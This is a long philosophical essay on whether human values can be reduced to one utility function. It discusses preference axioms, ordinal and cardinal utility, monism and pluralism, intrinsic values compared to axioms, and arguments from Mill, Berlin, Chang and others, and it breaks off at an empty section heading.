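# Can human values be reduced to a single utility function?

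## What it would mean to reduce values to one function

A value here is something that counts in favour of an option, such as pleasure, knowledge, honesty, friendship, or the health of one's children. People value some things only as means, such as money, which hardly anyone would want if it bought nothing. They value other things for their own sake, and philosophers call these intrinsic values (some write "final" or "terminal"). Most people seem to hold several intrinsic values, and sooner or later two of them count in favour of incompatible options, which is called a value conflict. For example, someone who cares about both honesty and kindness faces a value conflict when a friend who has written a bad novel asks for an opinion.

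People do choose in such cases, often with some regularity. This regularity suggests an old idea, that a single quantity lies behind the many values and that choosing well means getting as much of it as possible. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, took the quantity to be pleasure. Modern economists and decision theorists write it as a utility function, and many of them decline to say what, if anything, it measures. So "reducing values to one function" can be a strong claim or a weak one, and it helps to start with the weakest version.

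### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

Utility functions are built from preferences. To prefer A to B is to judge A more desirable or choiceworthy than B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to somebody and ranks one thing against another. "Honesty matters" does not rank anything. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how AI researchers model what people want, calls preference a "thin" concept because it puts two options in order and leaves out why. On the paper's account, people construct preferences from reasons, which include values such as honesty and helpfulness. If the resulting preferences are orderly enough, a utility function can represent them as numbers.

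"Orderly enough" comes down to two conditions. Completeness requires that of any two options the person either prefers one or finds the two equally good. Transitivity requires that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. (Decision theorists usually state it for "at least as good as", so that it covers ties too.)

Both conditions are more open to dispute than they look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares two more people in the world learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Completeness requires a person to prefer one of these or hold that they are exactly equal. Whether a reasonable person must do so depends on what a preference is. If it is just whatever the person would pick, completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to pick will pick something. But if it is a judgment, the person may not have one. Many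 philosophers therefore deny that rationality requires completeness, and most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that the person could fill in the gaps without breaking any of the other conditions.

The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She is now thirty cents poorer with the same stamp, and the dealer can begin again. (The argument assumes that she would always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has paid already, and one can dispute that.) Larry Temkin has argued that transitivity can fail when options differ in kind. Suppose speed stands out when someone compares cars A and B, safety when they compare B and C, and looks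 when they compare A and C. The three verdicts may then form a cycle. John Broome replies that "better than" is transitive by its meaning. If the comparison changes how the person sees a car, the description of the car should include that; otherwise, the car's merits stay the same whatever it is compared with. Temkin's case bears directly on people with several values, since having several considerations makes the cycle possible.

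A utility function is a rule that gives each option one number, so that a higher number always goes with the preferred option and equal numbers go with ties. When the options are finite in number, such a function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and transitive. The reason is not deep. Line the options up from worst to best, let ties share a place, and number the places. Conversely, numbers have no gaps or cycles in their order, so a ranking with a gap or a cycle cannot match them. (With infinitely many options, even a complete and transitive ranking may have no utility function.)

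The theorem doesn't depend on how a person arrives at her preferences. She doesn't have to calculate anything, and she can have many different reasons, including unselfish ones. For example, someone who ranks every lie below every truth for reasons of conscience also has a utility function, as long as the rest of her ranking meets the theorem's conditions.

### How much the numbers mean

Suppose someone ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent this ranking, and so do 1, 2 and 900. These utilities are ordinal, which means that only their order carries information, not the size of the gaps between them. Arithmetic on ordinal utilities therefore gives meaningless results. For example, if one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4 and another pair has 0 and 5, the first pair has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But we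 could replace the 5 with 10 without changing the order of the four options, and then the second pair would have the higher average, 5 against 3.

Giving the gaps between utilities a meaning requires more information about the person. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, got it from gambles. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and we adjust the chance until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. If they are assigned 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, but on both utility scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times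 the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Utilities whose differences can be compared in this way are called cardinal, or more exactly interval-scale. They require the person's ranking of gambles to meet conditions beyond completeness and transitivity.

The traveller's utilities represent preferences, so they don't establish that Bangkok would do the traveller three quarters as much good as Cardiff, counting from Amsterdam. Broome complains in *Lessons from economics* that economists use "utility" both for a number that represents a person's preferences and for the person's good, and that philosophers have picked up the habit. If the two were the same, one unit of benefit for certain would always be as good for a person as an even chance of two units or nothing. That may be true, but defining a word can't establish it, and Broome finds it implausible because the safe option may well be better. Kenneth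 Arrow had made a related point in 1951. If we square the values on von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, we can describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of the new values. Their scale is the convenient one for describing choices under risk, but Arrow saw no special ethical significance in it.

### Representation, common measure, monism

At least three claims go under the heading of reduction.

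The weakest claim, *representation*, is that one function represents the person's ranking of options. For a finite set of options, this is true if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

A stronger claim is that all values share a *common measure*, a single unit that can express how much honesty is worth how much kindness. A government relies on such a unit when it compares, in dollars, the lives a safety rule would save with the price of the equipment. Values that lack a common measure are incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, separates two ways of denying a common measure. One can hold only that no single unit covers all values, which still allows some values to share one, or that no two values share a unit.

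The strongest claim is *monism*, the view that all other values reduce to one ultimate value. In Chang's example, a painting's beauty reduces to pleasure if its beauty is nothing more than the pleasure it gives to those who look at it. *Pluralism* is the view that there are several ultimate values, none of which reduces to another or to any further value.

Monism normally brings a common measure with it: if everything good is good as a quantity of pleasure, then pleasure is the unit. And anyone who ranks options by their totals in a common unit has a ranking that a function can represent, because the totals are numbers already. (The step from monism to a common measure is not airtight. Michael Stocker has argued that even pleasure has irreducibly different aspects, such as the sharp rush of good news and a slow afternoon on the beach, in which case it is less clear that amounts of it lie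 along one line.)

The converse inferences do not hold. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes, oatmeal may be clearly better than cereal even though nobody can say how much better. Assigning 2 to oatmeal and 1 to cereal gives a valid utility function, but no unit for trading taste against nourishment. A person can order a list of options in this way, by priority, and a utility function will still represent the ordering.

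Cardinal utilities would close the gap only with a strong further assumption. They measure how much more someone prefers one option to another, relative to some third, but they apply to whole options. Splitting an option's utility into a part for honesty and a part for kindness requires assuming that the worth of a bit more of one value doesn't depend on how much of the other is present. Chang offers a case where this assumption looks false. Adding pleasure to a life without changing anything else in it may fail to make the life better, because the pleasure is now out of proportion to the rest.

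A common measure does not establish monism either. A supermarket prices bread and soap on one scale, but that doesn't make soap a kind of bread, or make money what is good about both. James Griffin made the corresponding point about a person's own good, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) reports. He argued that there can be a "super-scale" without a "super-value", because we rank different goods by what they are worth to a life and derive the quantities from the ranking. Worth to a life may itself be a super-value, which would make Griffin a monist after all. But that would count more against his choice of scale than against the logical point, since a unit can record rates of exchange without being what makes the things exchanged worth having. Inferring monism from a common scale requires the further premise that people can weigh two considerations only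 if both are instances of some third. Bernard Williams called that assumption "at once very powerful and utterly baseless", and pointed out that people weigh aesthetic considerations against economic ones without treating either as a case of the other.

Evidence that people choose consistently therefore supports representation but no stronger claim. Denying monism is also not, by itself, an argument against utility functions.

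### A painful truth and a white lie

Back to the friend with the novel. Suppose that telling the painful truth scores 8 for honesty and 2 for kindness, and that a white lie scores 3 for honesty (it is at least tactfully vague) and 7 for kindness. The simplest way to make one function out of two values is a weighted sum. Give honesty a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and kindness the remainder, 1 − *w*. Then

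truth: 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*

lie: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

The two scores are equal when 10*w* = 5, or *w* = 0.5. The truth scores higher when *w* is 0.6, by 5.6 to 4.6, and the lie scores higher when *w* is 0.4, by 5.4 to 4.4.

The weight *w* cannot be derived from the honesty and kindness scores. The honesty scores measure how much more honest the truth is than the lie, and the kindness scores measure how the two differ in kindness. Neither set compares a point of honesty with a point of kindness, and more careful scoring would not supply that comparison.

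Whether a weight of 0.5 treats the values equally depends on the scales used to score them. Suppose we mark honesty out of 100 instead of 10, so that the truth scores 80 and the lie 30, and leave kindness alone. Nothing about honesty has changed, but the ranking now flips at *w* = 1/11, or about 0.09, and at 0.5 the truth wins by 41 to 18.5. "Equal weights" means nothing until someone has decided how much honesty goes with how much kindness, which is what the weight was supposed to express. The problem is worse if the honesty scores are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. We may then replace the 8 on the original scale with a 4, since 4 is still more than 3, and the flip moves to 5/6.

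Monists can explain what sets *w*, which is a large part of monism's appeal. If honesty and kindness matter only for the happiness they bring, then *w* depends on how much happiness a point of each produces, which is a factual question, though a hard one. Pluralists need another basis for *w*, and the natural one is the circumstances. Presumably *w* should be higher if the friend is about to give up a job to write full-time, and lower if the friend is dying. Chang argues that even the values and the circumstances together are not enough, because how far a circumstance affects the weights depends on what matters in the choice, and this has content of its own. Chang proposes a more comprehensive value that has the competing values as parts. It is unclear how such a value would set their proportions except by stipulation, as a recipe does for the gin and vermouth in a martini.

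The choice itself is easy to represent with a utility function. If the person tells the truth, a function that assigns 1 to the truth and 0 to the lie represents her preference. An observer who assumes that she weighed the two values by this formula can infer that her *w* was above 0.5, but every value from there up to 1 fits her choice equally well, and so does the hypothesis that she never lies and weighed nothing. Because the observer infers the weight from the choice, it can't help someone who has yet to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that even where people do settle on a trade-off between their values, a utility function contains no information about their reasons for it.

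The philosopher and historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin is the best-known critic of the idea that a formula could settle such conflicts. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he held that human ends are many, that some are incompatible in principle, and that grading them all on one scale treats moral decision as a job for a slide rule. These conflicts occur within one person as well as between people. *The Pursuit of the Ideal* gives the example of someone for whom strict justice and mercy are both ultimate, and concludes that "we are doomed to choose, and every choice may entail an irreparable loss." Berlin is attacking both monism and the idea of a common measure, but conflict between ends would not by itself refute either. Two job offers that differ only in salary also exclude each other, and money measures both. His case rests on the further claim that the conflicting ends are equally ultimate,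 so that more of one need not make up for the loss of the other. Someone who accepts all of this may still prefer, on balance, to tell the friend the truth.

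## Intrinsic values as axioms

Berlin gave the example of a person who holds both justice and mercy as ultimate values. According to an old argument, anyone who wants things for reasons must want at least one thing for its own sake. If that is right, intrinsic values look like the axioms of a mathematical theory, though the comparison is useful only up to a point.

### Where reasons stop

Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and wanting anything would be pointless. David Hume developed the argument in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his moral *Enquiry* of 1751. A man asked why he exercises will say that he wants to stay healthy. Asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness hurts. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. He might instead say that he wants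 health because he needs it for his work, works for money, and wants money for the pleasure it buys, but that longer chain also ends. Hume concludes that "something must be desirable on its own account". In his view, reasoning can trace the chain, but what people want for its own sake depends on human feeling.

Both of these chains end in pleasure or the absence of pain, which could suggest that Hume is a monist, but a few lines later he calls virtue an end as well, which people want without expecting any reward. His regress argument implies that every chain of reasons has a last link, but different chains can have different ones. The argument is therefore compatible with both monism and pluralism.

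The argument also has a gap, because a chain of reasons could loop back on itself instead of ending. Someone might exercise to stay healthy, stay healthy to work, work to earn, and earn to pay for the gym. Each step has a reason, but none of these reasons explains why they should continue the whole cycle. If they say that they simply like living this way, then their reasons do end, but with a way of life rather than any single part of it.

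Hume's argument was about what people want, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) makes the same argument about what is good. Helping people in need is good, perhaps because it is good that their needs be met, and that may be good because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something "just is" good, and everything earlier in the chain is good because of it. The two chains can end in different places. A person may want revenge for its own sake, but it would take a further argument to show that revenge is good.

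### Telling ends from means

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, illustrates the difference between means and ends with a numerical example in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A woman whose sister has pneumonia assigns utility 1 to her sister's survival and 0 to her sister's death. The chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. The expected utility (the average of the utilities, weighted by their probabilities) is therefore 0.9 for giving the drug and 0.3 for withholding it, so she gives it. If she came to believe that penicillin would cut the chance of survival to 0.1, she would withhold it, but the utilities she assigns to survival and death would not change. Penicillin has no utility of its own in this calculation. She values it only for what she believes it does, so a function that captures her values needs to assign utilities only to the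 ends.

Ends are hard to identify. People use the same verb for means ("I want to give her penicillin") and ends ("I want her to live"), and Yudkowsky doubts that they can list their own ends without a lot of error-prone investigation. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore proposed testing whether a thing is intrinsically good by imagining it "in absolute isolation" and asking whether its existence would be good. In isolation the thing has no consequences, so any value it still has is not its value as a means. Moore used such thought experiments against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good. A hedonist has to hold that a world containing only pleasure is better than a world with very slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, moral qualities and the enjoyment of beauty. Moore found this absurd, though a hedonist can accept it.

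Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, gives a modern version of the test, which asks whether a person would still value a thing if it caused nothing else. By this test, one's own pleasure is an intrinsic value and money is not. The test is easy to get wrong. Someone who imagines a heap of gold coins may rule out spending them but still be thinking of the statue she could cast from them. Greenberg also surveyed Americans about 60 candidate values. Of the respondents, 74% reported their own happiness as an intrinsic value, 69% the happiness of people they know, 60% that humans be kind to each other, and 57% that humans be free to pursue what they choose. The nine percentages that Greenberg gives for this sample add up to 528, so the average respondent accepted more than five of those nine values. Greenberg warns that intrinsic values are very hard to measure, and the figures support this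 warning. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans want to be happy only as a means to something else. Some of them probably understood the question differently, and other respondents may have listed means as ends.

### Ends that depend on something outside them

Moore's test removes a thing's history and its relations to people as well as its consequences, and some things seem to matter as ends because of their history or relations. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation. A person may treasure it for its own sake and have no use for it, but in an otherwise empty universe it would be an ordinary pen.

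In *Two distinctions in goodness* (1996, first published in 1983), Korsgaard argues that philosophers had conflated two distinctions. One is between ends and means, and the other is between value a thing has because of its own nature and value it gets from some other source. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen explain that the two had seemed to coincide because valuing a thing for its own sake had seemed the same as valuing it for the properties it has in itself. Lincoln's pen is a counterexample, since it is an end whose value depends on what Lincoln did with it. Korsgaard goes further and suggests that people can value a finely made instrument, such as a beautifully enamelled frying pan, as an end on condition that it is useful.

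Moore still has defenders. One reply, in the spirit of the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, assigns the value to a fact rather than to the pan itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the fact that the pan plays a certain role in people's lives. That fact already includes the people, so its value can depend on its own nature alone. This move from things to facts seems to work for any example, which protects it from counterexamples but also makes it hard to test. In *The Concept of Intrinsic Goodness*, Tucker (2017) argues that "final value", Korsgaard's side's term for what Lincoln's pen has, is ambiguous. If it means the value a thing has as an end, Tucker thinks Moore's side can resist the separation. If it means any value that does not derive from another value, Moore's kind may still be the most important variety.

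In a value conflict, it matters which things a person wants as ends, whatever their value depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia keeps the name "intrinsic value" for the value of such things because the usage is so old. Moore's test is therefore better at confirming ends than at ruling them out. A thing that would still be good if it existed alone is more than a means, but one that fails this test may still be an end.

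### Long lists and short ones

Philosophers who have written down what is intrinsically good disagree mostly about length. William Frankena's list from 1973 is one of the longest. It starts with life and consciousness and includes health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, virtue, love and friendship, justice in how goods are distributed, achievement, self-expression, freedom, security, novelty, and the esteem of others. Ross had managed with four, as Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, reports: virtue, knowledge, pleasure (so long as it is innocent and deserved), and a match between how good people are and how happy they are. Moore thought the greatest goods were personal affection and the appreciation of beauty. (Moore also held that goodness itself is a single property, but one property can belong to many kinds of thing.)

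A list of intrinsic values can be shortened when the value of one entry is explained by the value of others. Ross left out the enjoyment of art because he considered it a blend of pleasure and insight, which were both already on his list. Frankena did not list the love and knowledge of God separately because he had already included love and knowledge. Some of the entries Frankena kept also look reducible. Security, for instance, may be worth having only for the sake of the things it protects. According to Heathwood, a set of goods is irreducible when no member's value can be wholly explained by the value of the others.

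### How far the comparison with axioms goes

Mathematicians use axioms to prove other statements but don't prove the axioms themselves. Intrinsic values are similar, because a person uses them to justify other things but has no further value to justify them with. Heathwood's condition also has a close counterpart in mathematics, the independence of axioms. An axiom is independent when it can't be derived from the others, so a list with no redundant axioms contains only independent ones.

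Euclid's parallel postulate is a famous example of an axiom that can't be derived from the others. It amounts to the claim that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point not on that line. Mathematicians tried for some two thousand years to derive it from Euclid's other assumptions. In the nineteenth century they showed that this was impossible by describing geometries in which the other assumptions hold and this one is false. Ross argued in much the same way that the value of virtue is independent of the value of pleasure. Suppose two universes contain equal amounts of pleasure, but one is full of virtuous people and the other is full of vicious ones. If the first is better, pleasure can't be what makes it better. Now suppose the two contain equal amounts of virtue, but one is full of intense pleasure and the other is full of intense pain. If the first is better, the value of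 pleasure doesn't come from virtue either.

Ross's argument is weaker than the mathematicians' in that it depends on a judgement someone can refuse to make, whereas a geometry in which the parallel postulate fails settles the matter. J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, thought that people easily mistake a very reliable means for an end. Virtue usually leads to happiness, so people may keep preferring the virtuous universe out of habit, even when told that the pleasure is equal.

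Another difference is that mathematicians have some freedom in choosing their axioms. They can often adopt a theorem as an axiom and prove the old axiom from it. The relation "good because of" is harder to reverse. If exercise is good only because it leads to health, nobody can choose to start from exercise and make health good because of it.

The comparison between values and axioms is weaker when values conflict. If two axioms of a theory contradict each other, standard logic allows every statement to be proved, which makes the theory useless. Honesty and kindness conflict when a friend asks for an opinion of their bad novel, but neither value becomes useless as a result. If the friend's next book is good, both values favour saying so.

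That is partly because "honesty is good" and "kindness is good" do not contradict each other even in the first case. "Always choose the more honest option" and "always choose the kinder option" do give contradictory instructions about the novel, but few people hold their values in that form. Ross similarly treated duties as considerations that other duties can outweigh. A person with two conflicting values is therefore more like a geometer with too few axioms than one with contradictory axioms. Honesty and kindness do not settle what to tell the friend, just as Euclid's assumptions without the parallel postulate do not settle how many parallels to a line pass through a given point. The friend's critic can add a weight, like the *w* of the weighted sum, as the geometer can add a postulate. For a pluralist, that weight has much the same status as an axiom. Combining several intrinsic values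 into one function requires an assumption beyond the values themselves.

Intrinsic values also differ from axioms in that they have weight. A single exception would make an axiom false, but an intrinsic value can matter a great deal or a little, and it remains a value even when others outweigh it. The woman in Yudkowsky's example would presumably let her sister die if saving her meant the destruction of the Earth, but she would still value her sister's life for its own sake. A list of intrinsic values doesn't settle how they compare. Ross first held that pleasure and virtue could be measured on one scale of goodness, and later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that they could not be compared, though he kept both on his list.

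### Why these values?

Many people dislike lists of goods that look arbitrary, and Ben Bradley has developed an argument from this complaint. Heathwood states it for a list of five goods: accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. A pluralist who accepts this list has to explain why it includes these goods and not virtue or self-respect. If there is no explanation, the theory is incomplete. If there is one, it presumably names a feature that the five share and other candidates lack. But then that feature is what makes all five good, which is a monist view.

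A pluralist can reply that the demand begs the question. If there really are several basic goods, nothing further explains them, so asking for an explanation assumes that pluralism is false. Heathwood isn't satisfied with this, because other things being equal, the theory that leaves less unexplained is more likely to be true. A better reply is to ask the monist the same question. Bradley, in *Well-being and death*, defends the view that pleasure is what makes a life go well, and we can ask why pleasure is good and why nothing else is. Bradley has one unexplained good where the pluralist has five, but neither theory explains its starting points.

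Patricia Marino questions whether having fewer starting points is an advantage. In *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World*, she argues that the demand for a unified system does not suit people who value many things. If there are several values, she says, the explanation that mentions all of them is better because it is true. A monist can reply that this doesn't show there are several. But Marino also denies that there is any general reason to expect explanations from fewer principles to be better, and the comparison with axioms supports her. Mathematicians drop an axiom when they can derive it from the others, but they don't drop an independent one just to shorten the list, because they would lose theorems. So the length of a pluralist's list is no objection unless someone can show that part of it is redundant, as Ross did with the enjoyment of art.

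### Revising ends

The American pragmatist John Dewey objected to a fixed list of intrinsic values. He argued that circumstances change, that the solution to one problem produces the next, and that an end in one context is a means in another. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that nothing has intrinsic value. Even if something had it, he said, people could never know, so it could play no part in their reasoning.

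The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that one thing can be both an end and a means, as health can, and that failing to know whether anything has intrinsic value would not show that nothing does. The second answer is correct but doesn't fully address Beardsley's question, which was what use the idea of intrinsic value is. The idea is more useful for finding out what one values than for finding out what is good, because a person can at least ask herself what she would still want if it led to nothing else, though her answer may be unreliable.

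Dewey's point about change is harder to dismiss. Henry Richardson, in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), argues that people can reason about their ends as well as the means to them, by making the ends more specific and fitting them to one another. Suppose a surgeon wants to be excellent at her job and also a good mother, and keeps finding that she can't do both. She may come to think that excellence depends on how well she operates, not how many operations she does. She has then changed her idea of one end in light of the other, without giving up either or trading some of one for some of the other. Hume's picture, in which reasoning stops at the last link, doesn't seem to allow for this kind of reasoning.

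Intrinsic values can be revised and still serve as axioms. Mathematicians also revise their starting points in light of what follows from them, and part of the case for the axiom of choice in set theory is the number of useful theorems that depend on it. A starting point has no proof from anything more basic, but it can still be chosen after much comparison. So Richardson's view does not refute the regress argument. It does make it harder to write down a person's utility function from a list of her values. The surgeon's conflict changed what she meant by excellence, so a function fitted to her earlier choices would have scored her options by the old meaning.

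### Where the plurality comes from

Evolution offers an explanation of why people have several ends. Natural selection favours whatever leads to surviving offspring, but an animal doesn't have to want offspring for this to work, and most animals could not form the idea. It is enough for the animal to want food, safety, sex and company, and to protect its young, if these tended to lead to offspring in the conditions in which its ancestors lived. The wants then carry on by themselves when the connection breaks. People who use contraception still want sex, and people love the children they adopt. On this account there is no reason to expect the various drives to derive from one another in anyone's mind, although a single process produced them all. (This is a sketch of an explanation. Drives are not yet values, and upbringing and culture do a lot of work in between.)

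Reproduction is part of what causes parental love, but it isn't parents' reason for loving their children. The regress argument is about reasons, so this causal role doesn't make reproduction the one ultimate value. An evolutionary origin doesn't justify a value either, since a taste for revenge may well have helped our ancestors reproduce too.

Some monists instead use evolution to discredit pluralism. Roger Crisp argues that believing in the intrinsic value of several of the usual candidates would have been an evolutionary advantage, whether or not they had any. If so, people's belief that these things are valuable in themselves is poor evidence that they are. Heathwood warns that such arguments may discredit every value judgement. Hating pain also helps creatures survive, so a hedonist who dismisses the value of friendship on these grounds has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply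 to the badness of pain.

Smart's explanation, that people mistake reliable means for ends, avoids this problem because it doesn't cast doubt on the value of pleasure. But it works only if people are mistaken. Someone may start reading history for fun and after some years want to know what happened even when finding out is tedious. Knowledge has become one of her ends, so she is not wrong about what she values. She could still be wrong that knowledge is good in itself, but how she came to want it doesn't settle that.

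## Whether one ultimate value lies behind all the others

Someone who starts reading history for fun and comes to want the knowledge for its own sake has at least two ends. Monists can accept this, because their claim is about what makes things worth wanting. They think knowledge, friendship and everything else of value owe their value to a single source, though they disagree about what that source is.

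### Pleasure, satisfied preferences, or goodness itself

Hedonists think the one ultimate value is pleasure, along with freedom from pain. One objection is that pleasure isn't one thing, because drinking a beer feels nothing like solving a crossword. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, gives the hedonist's answer, which compares pleasantness to loudness. Nobody hears loudness on its own, but people can rank sounds by it even when the sounds differ completely in pitch and timbre. If pleasantness is similar, a pleasure has a size that depends on its intensity and duration.

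Hedonists still have to weigh pleasure against pain. Bentham held that a pain is as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. Others think the pain is worse, and measuring the intensities more carefully wouldn't settle the disagreement. So hedonism may contain two basic values, and how much of one offsets the other would need its own justification.

A more famous objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which stimulates the brain to give its user the illusion of doing anything she likes, with all the pleasure that would bring. If only pleasure matters, a life spent on the machine would be ideal, but most people don't want to plug in.

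Preference theories make sense of their reluctance. On these theories, what is good for a person is getting what she wants, and most people want more than pleasant feelings. Sigmund Freud, for example, refused painkillers at the end of his life to keep his mind clear. Hurka points out that a hedonist has to call such a preference a mistake whenever the alternative would be more pleasant, but a preference theorist doesn't. Preference theories are an unusual kind of monism. If someone wants hot baths, doughnuts and knowledge, she wants each for what it is, not as a means to satisfaction, and the three have nothing in common except that she wants them.

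The problem for preference theories is that people want things that are bad for them, often because they are misinformed. Many preference theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were informed and rational. But information changes desires by showing people what things are like, which suggests that the features of those things matter, and there may be many such features. Griffin, who defended such a theory, saw the danger that a desire theory might become plausible only if it stopped being a desire theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whatever restricts which desires count looks like a further value, beyond the satisfaction of desires.

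Moore thought the value behind all the others was goodness itself, a simple property that pleasure, knowledge and love have in different amounts, and that comparing goods means comparing those amounts. Judith Jarvis Thomson replied that nothing is simply good. A good fountain pen and a good logic book are good in different ways, and she could make no sense of someone who called certain books "just plain bad things" rather than bad to read or bad for children.

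Whether Moore counts as a monist depends on whether one counts the properties that make things good or the kinds of goodness, a distinction Tucker draws in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*. Moore believed that many properties make things good, such as being a pleasure or being beautiful, but that there is only one kind of goodness. A hedonist believes there is only one such property and one kind of goodness, while Berlin and Stocker believe there are many kinds of goodness. So an argument that there is only one kind of goodness is not by itself an argument for hedonism.

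### Mill's umpire

John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English utilitarian, made the best-known case for a single standard. He argued in *A System of Logic* that there can be only one ultimate standard for judging ends. If there were several, an action might be right by one standard and wrong by another, and people would need "some more general principle as umpire between them". He thought that the standard was the happiness of all sentient beings. In *Utilitarianism*, he added that where moral laws all have independent authority, people who claim to rank them are mostly rationalising and are free to follow their own desires.

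This argument establishes less than Mill wanted, as *Utilitarianism* itself shows. Early in the book, he says that there should be either one fundamental principle or several with a definite order of precedence. Someone who always puts honesty first, and considers kindness only to break ties, can resolve every conflict between the two without treating either as a form of something else. Mill could ask what justifies this order, but he requires both a single principle and a rule for ordering several to be self-evident, so he gives no reason here to prefer the single principle.

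Mill also didn't think that people should always aim at happiness. He thought each person should treat nobility of character as an end, even when doing so reduces happiness in the particular case, because people who care about it make the world happier on the whole. In his view, happiness justifies other ends, but people should still pursue those ends for their own sake. If he is right, a person who finds by introspection that she wants several things for their own sake has learned nothing about whether one value justifies them all.

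### The weighing argument

Mill started from the need to settle conflicts. A more ambitious argument starts from what it takes to settle them rationally:

1. To choose rationally between two conflicting values, a person has to weigh them against each other.
2. To weigh two things is to compare them on a dimension that they share.
3. The shared dimension is what ultimately matters, and the two values matter only because of it.

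If all three premises are true, two values cannot both be ultimate if a person can choose rationally between them. (Strictly, different pairs of values might share different dimensions. But then these dimensions could conflict too, and the argument would apply to them in turn.)

Teo Ajantaival, who writes about the ethics of suffering, made this argument in an online discussion of human values. A pair of scales can compare two objects because both have mass. Ajantaival reasoned that two ultimate values can likewise be weighed against each other only if they share something, so either one can be translated into the other or both are means to a third. Ajantaival claimed to ultimately care only about suffering, and described becoming a monist as a healthy process of unification.

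Kaj Sotala, who has written about the mind as a collection of competing parts, answered with an imaginary mind that follows four rules. Normally it wants games. When its blood sugar is low, it wants food. When it is in danger, it wants to run away, but if its blood sugar is also low, it wants to freeze. Evolution may have selected these rules because they helped the mind's ancestors survive on average, but the mind doesn't calculate its chances of survival, or anything else, when it switches from one desire to another. Sotala compared this mind to a government, where the outcome of a dispute over values depends on voting systems, parliamentary procedure and tradition, and no higher value decides it.

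This example shows that a mind can settle conflicts without a common currency. The fourth rule is the clearest case, because neither hunger nor danger alone makes the mind want to freeze, so it isn't just following the stronger of two desires. A utility function can still represent what it does in each situation, by assigning 1 to the option it takes and 0 to the rest. But the first premise is about rational choice, and Ajantaival could reply that this mind doesn't choose rationally, because it has no reason for freezing that it could give to someone who thought running was better. Sotala's model may well describe how people often behave, but as a reply to the weighing argument, it leaves open whether people who deliberate about a conflict must be doing something more.

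In the *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurable values, Chang argues that every justified choice depends on how the options compare. Suppose the judge of a piano competition has to choose between Anastice and Beatrice on the basis of musical talent. The judge picks Anastice and praises her delightful phrasing. This doesn't justify the choice if Beatrice is the more talented pianist overall.

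Joseph Raz disagrees, arguing that reasons often show only that several options are eligible, and the person then simply chooses among them, as she might choose between a banana and a pear. That sounds right for fruit, but an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that in a moral choice it looks too much like picking at random. The first premise is therefore plausible for serious choices, if "weigh" just means "compare".

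### Comparing without measuring

Williams's objection that people weigh beauty against cost without any third consideration behind both applies to the second premise. The metaphor of weighing makes this premise seem more plausible than it is, because scales compare amounts, while people can compare things without measuring them. For example, people can know that Mozart was more creative than a hopeless painter without having a unit of creativity that applies to both music and painting.

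Chang agrees that comparison doesn't require a unit but thinks it does require a respect in which to compare, which she calls the "covering value." One stick can't be greater than another without being greater in length, mass or some other respect. "Philosophy is better than pushpin" (an old children's game) is incomplete until someone adds what it is better for, since philosophy may be better for understanding but worse for relaxation. Even chalk and cheese can be compared as housewarming gifts, and cheese is the better one.

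Griffin and others think that the respect in which values are compared can be a mere label. Accomplishment may simply matter more than pleasure, with "prudential value" only a name for the list on which both appear. Chang replies that such rankings change with what is at stake. An emergency-room doctor who could save lives for twenty hours a day, but stops after sixteen to have dinner, hasn't misjudged the value of life, even though human life seems more important than a good meal. Her choice is about how to live, and a good life includes some good meals.

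A covering value also differs from a quantity because more of something isn't always better, even by its own standard. A person can be too friendly to be a good friend. So the second premise is defensible if a "dimension" is only a respect in which one option can be better than another, but not if it has to be something that both options contain in some amount.

### Whether monism returns

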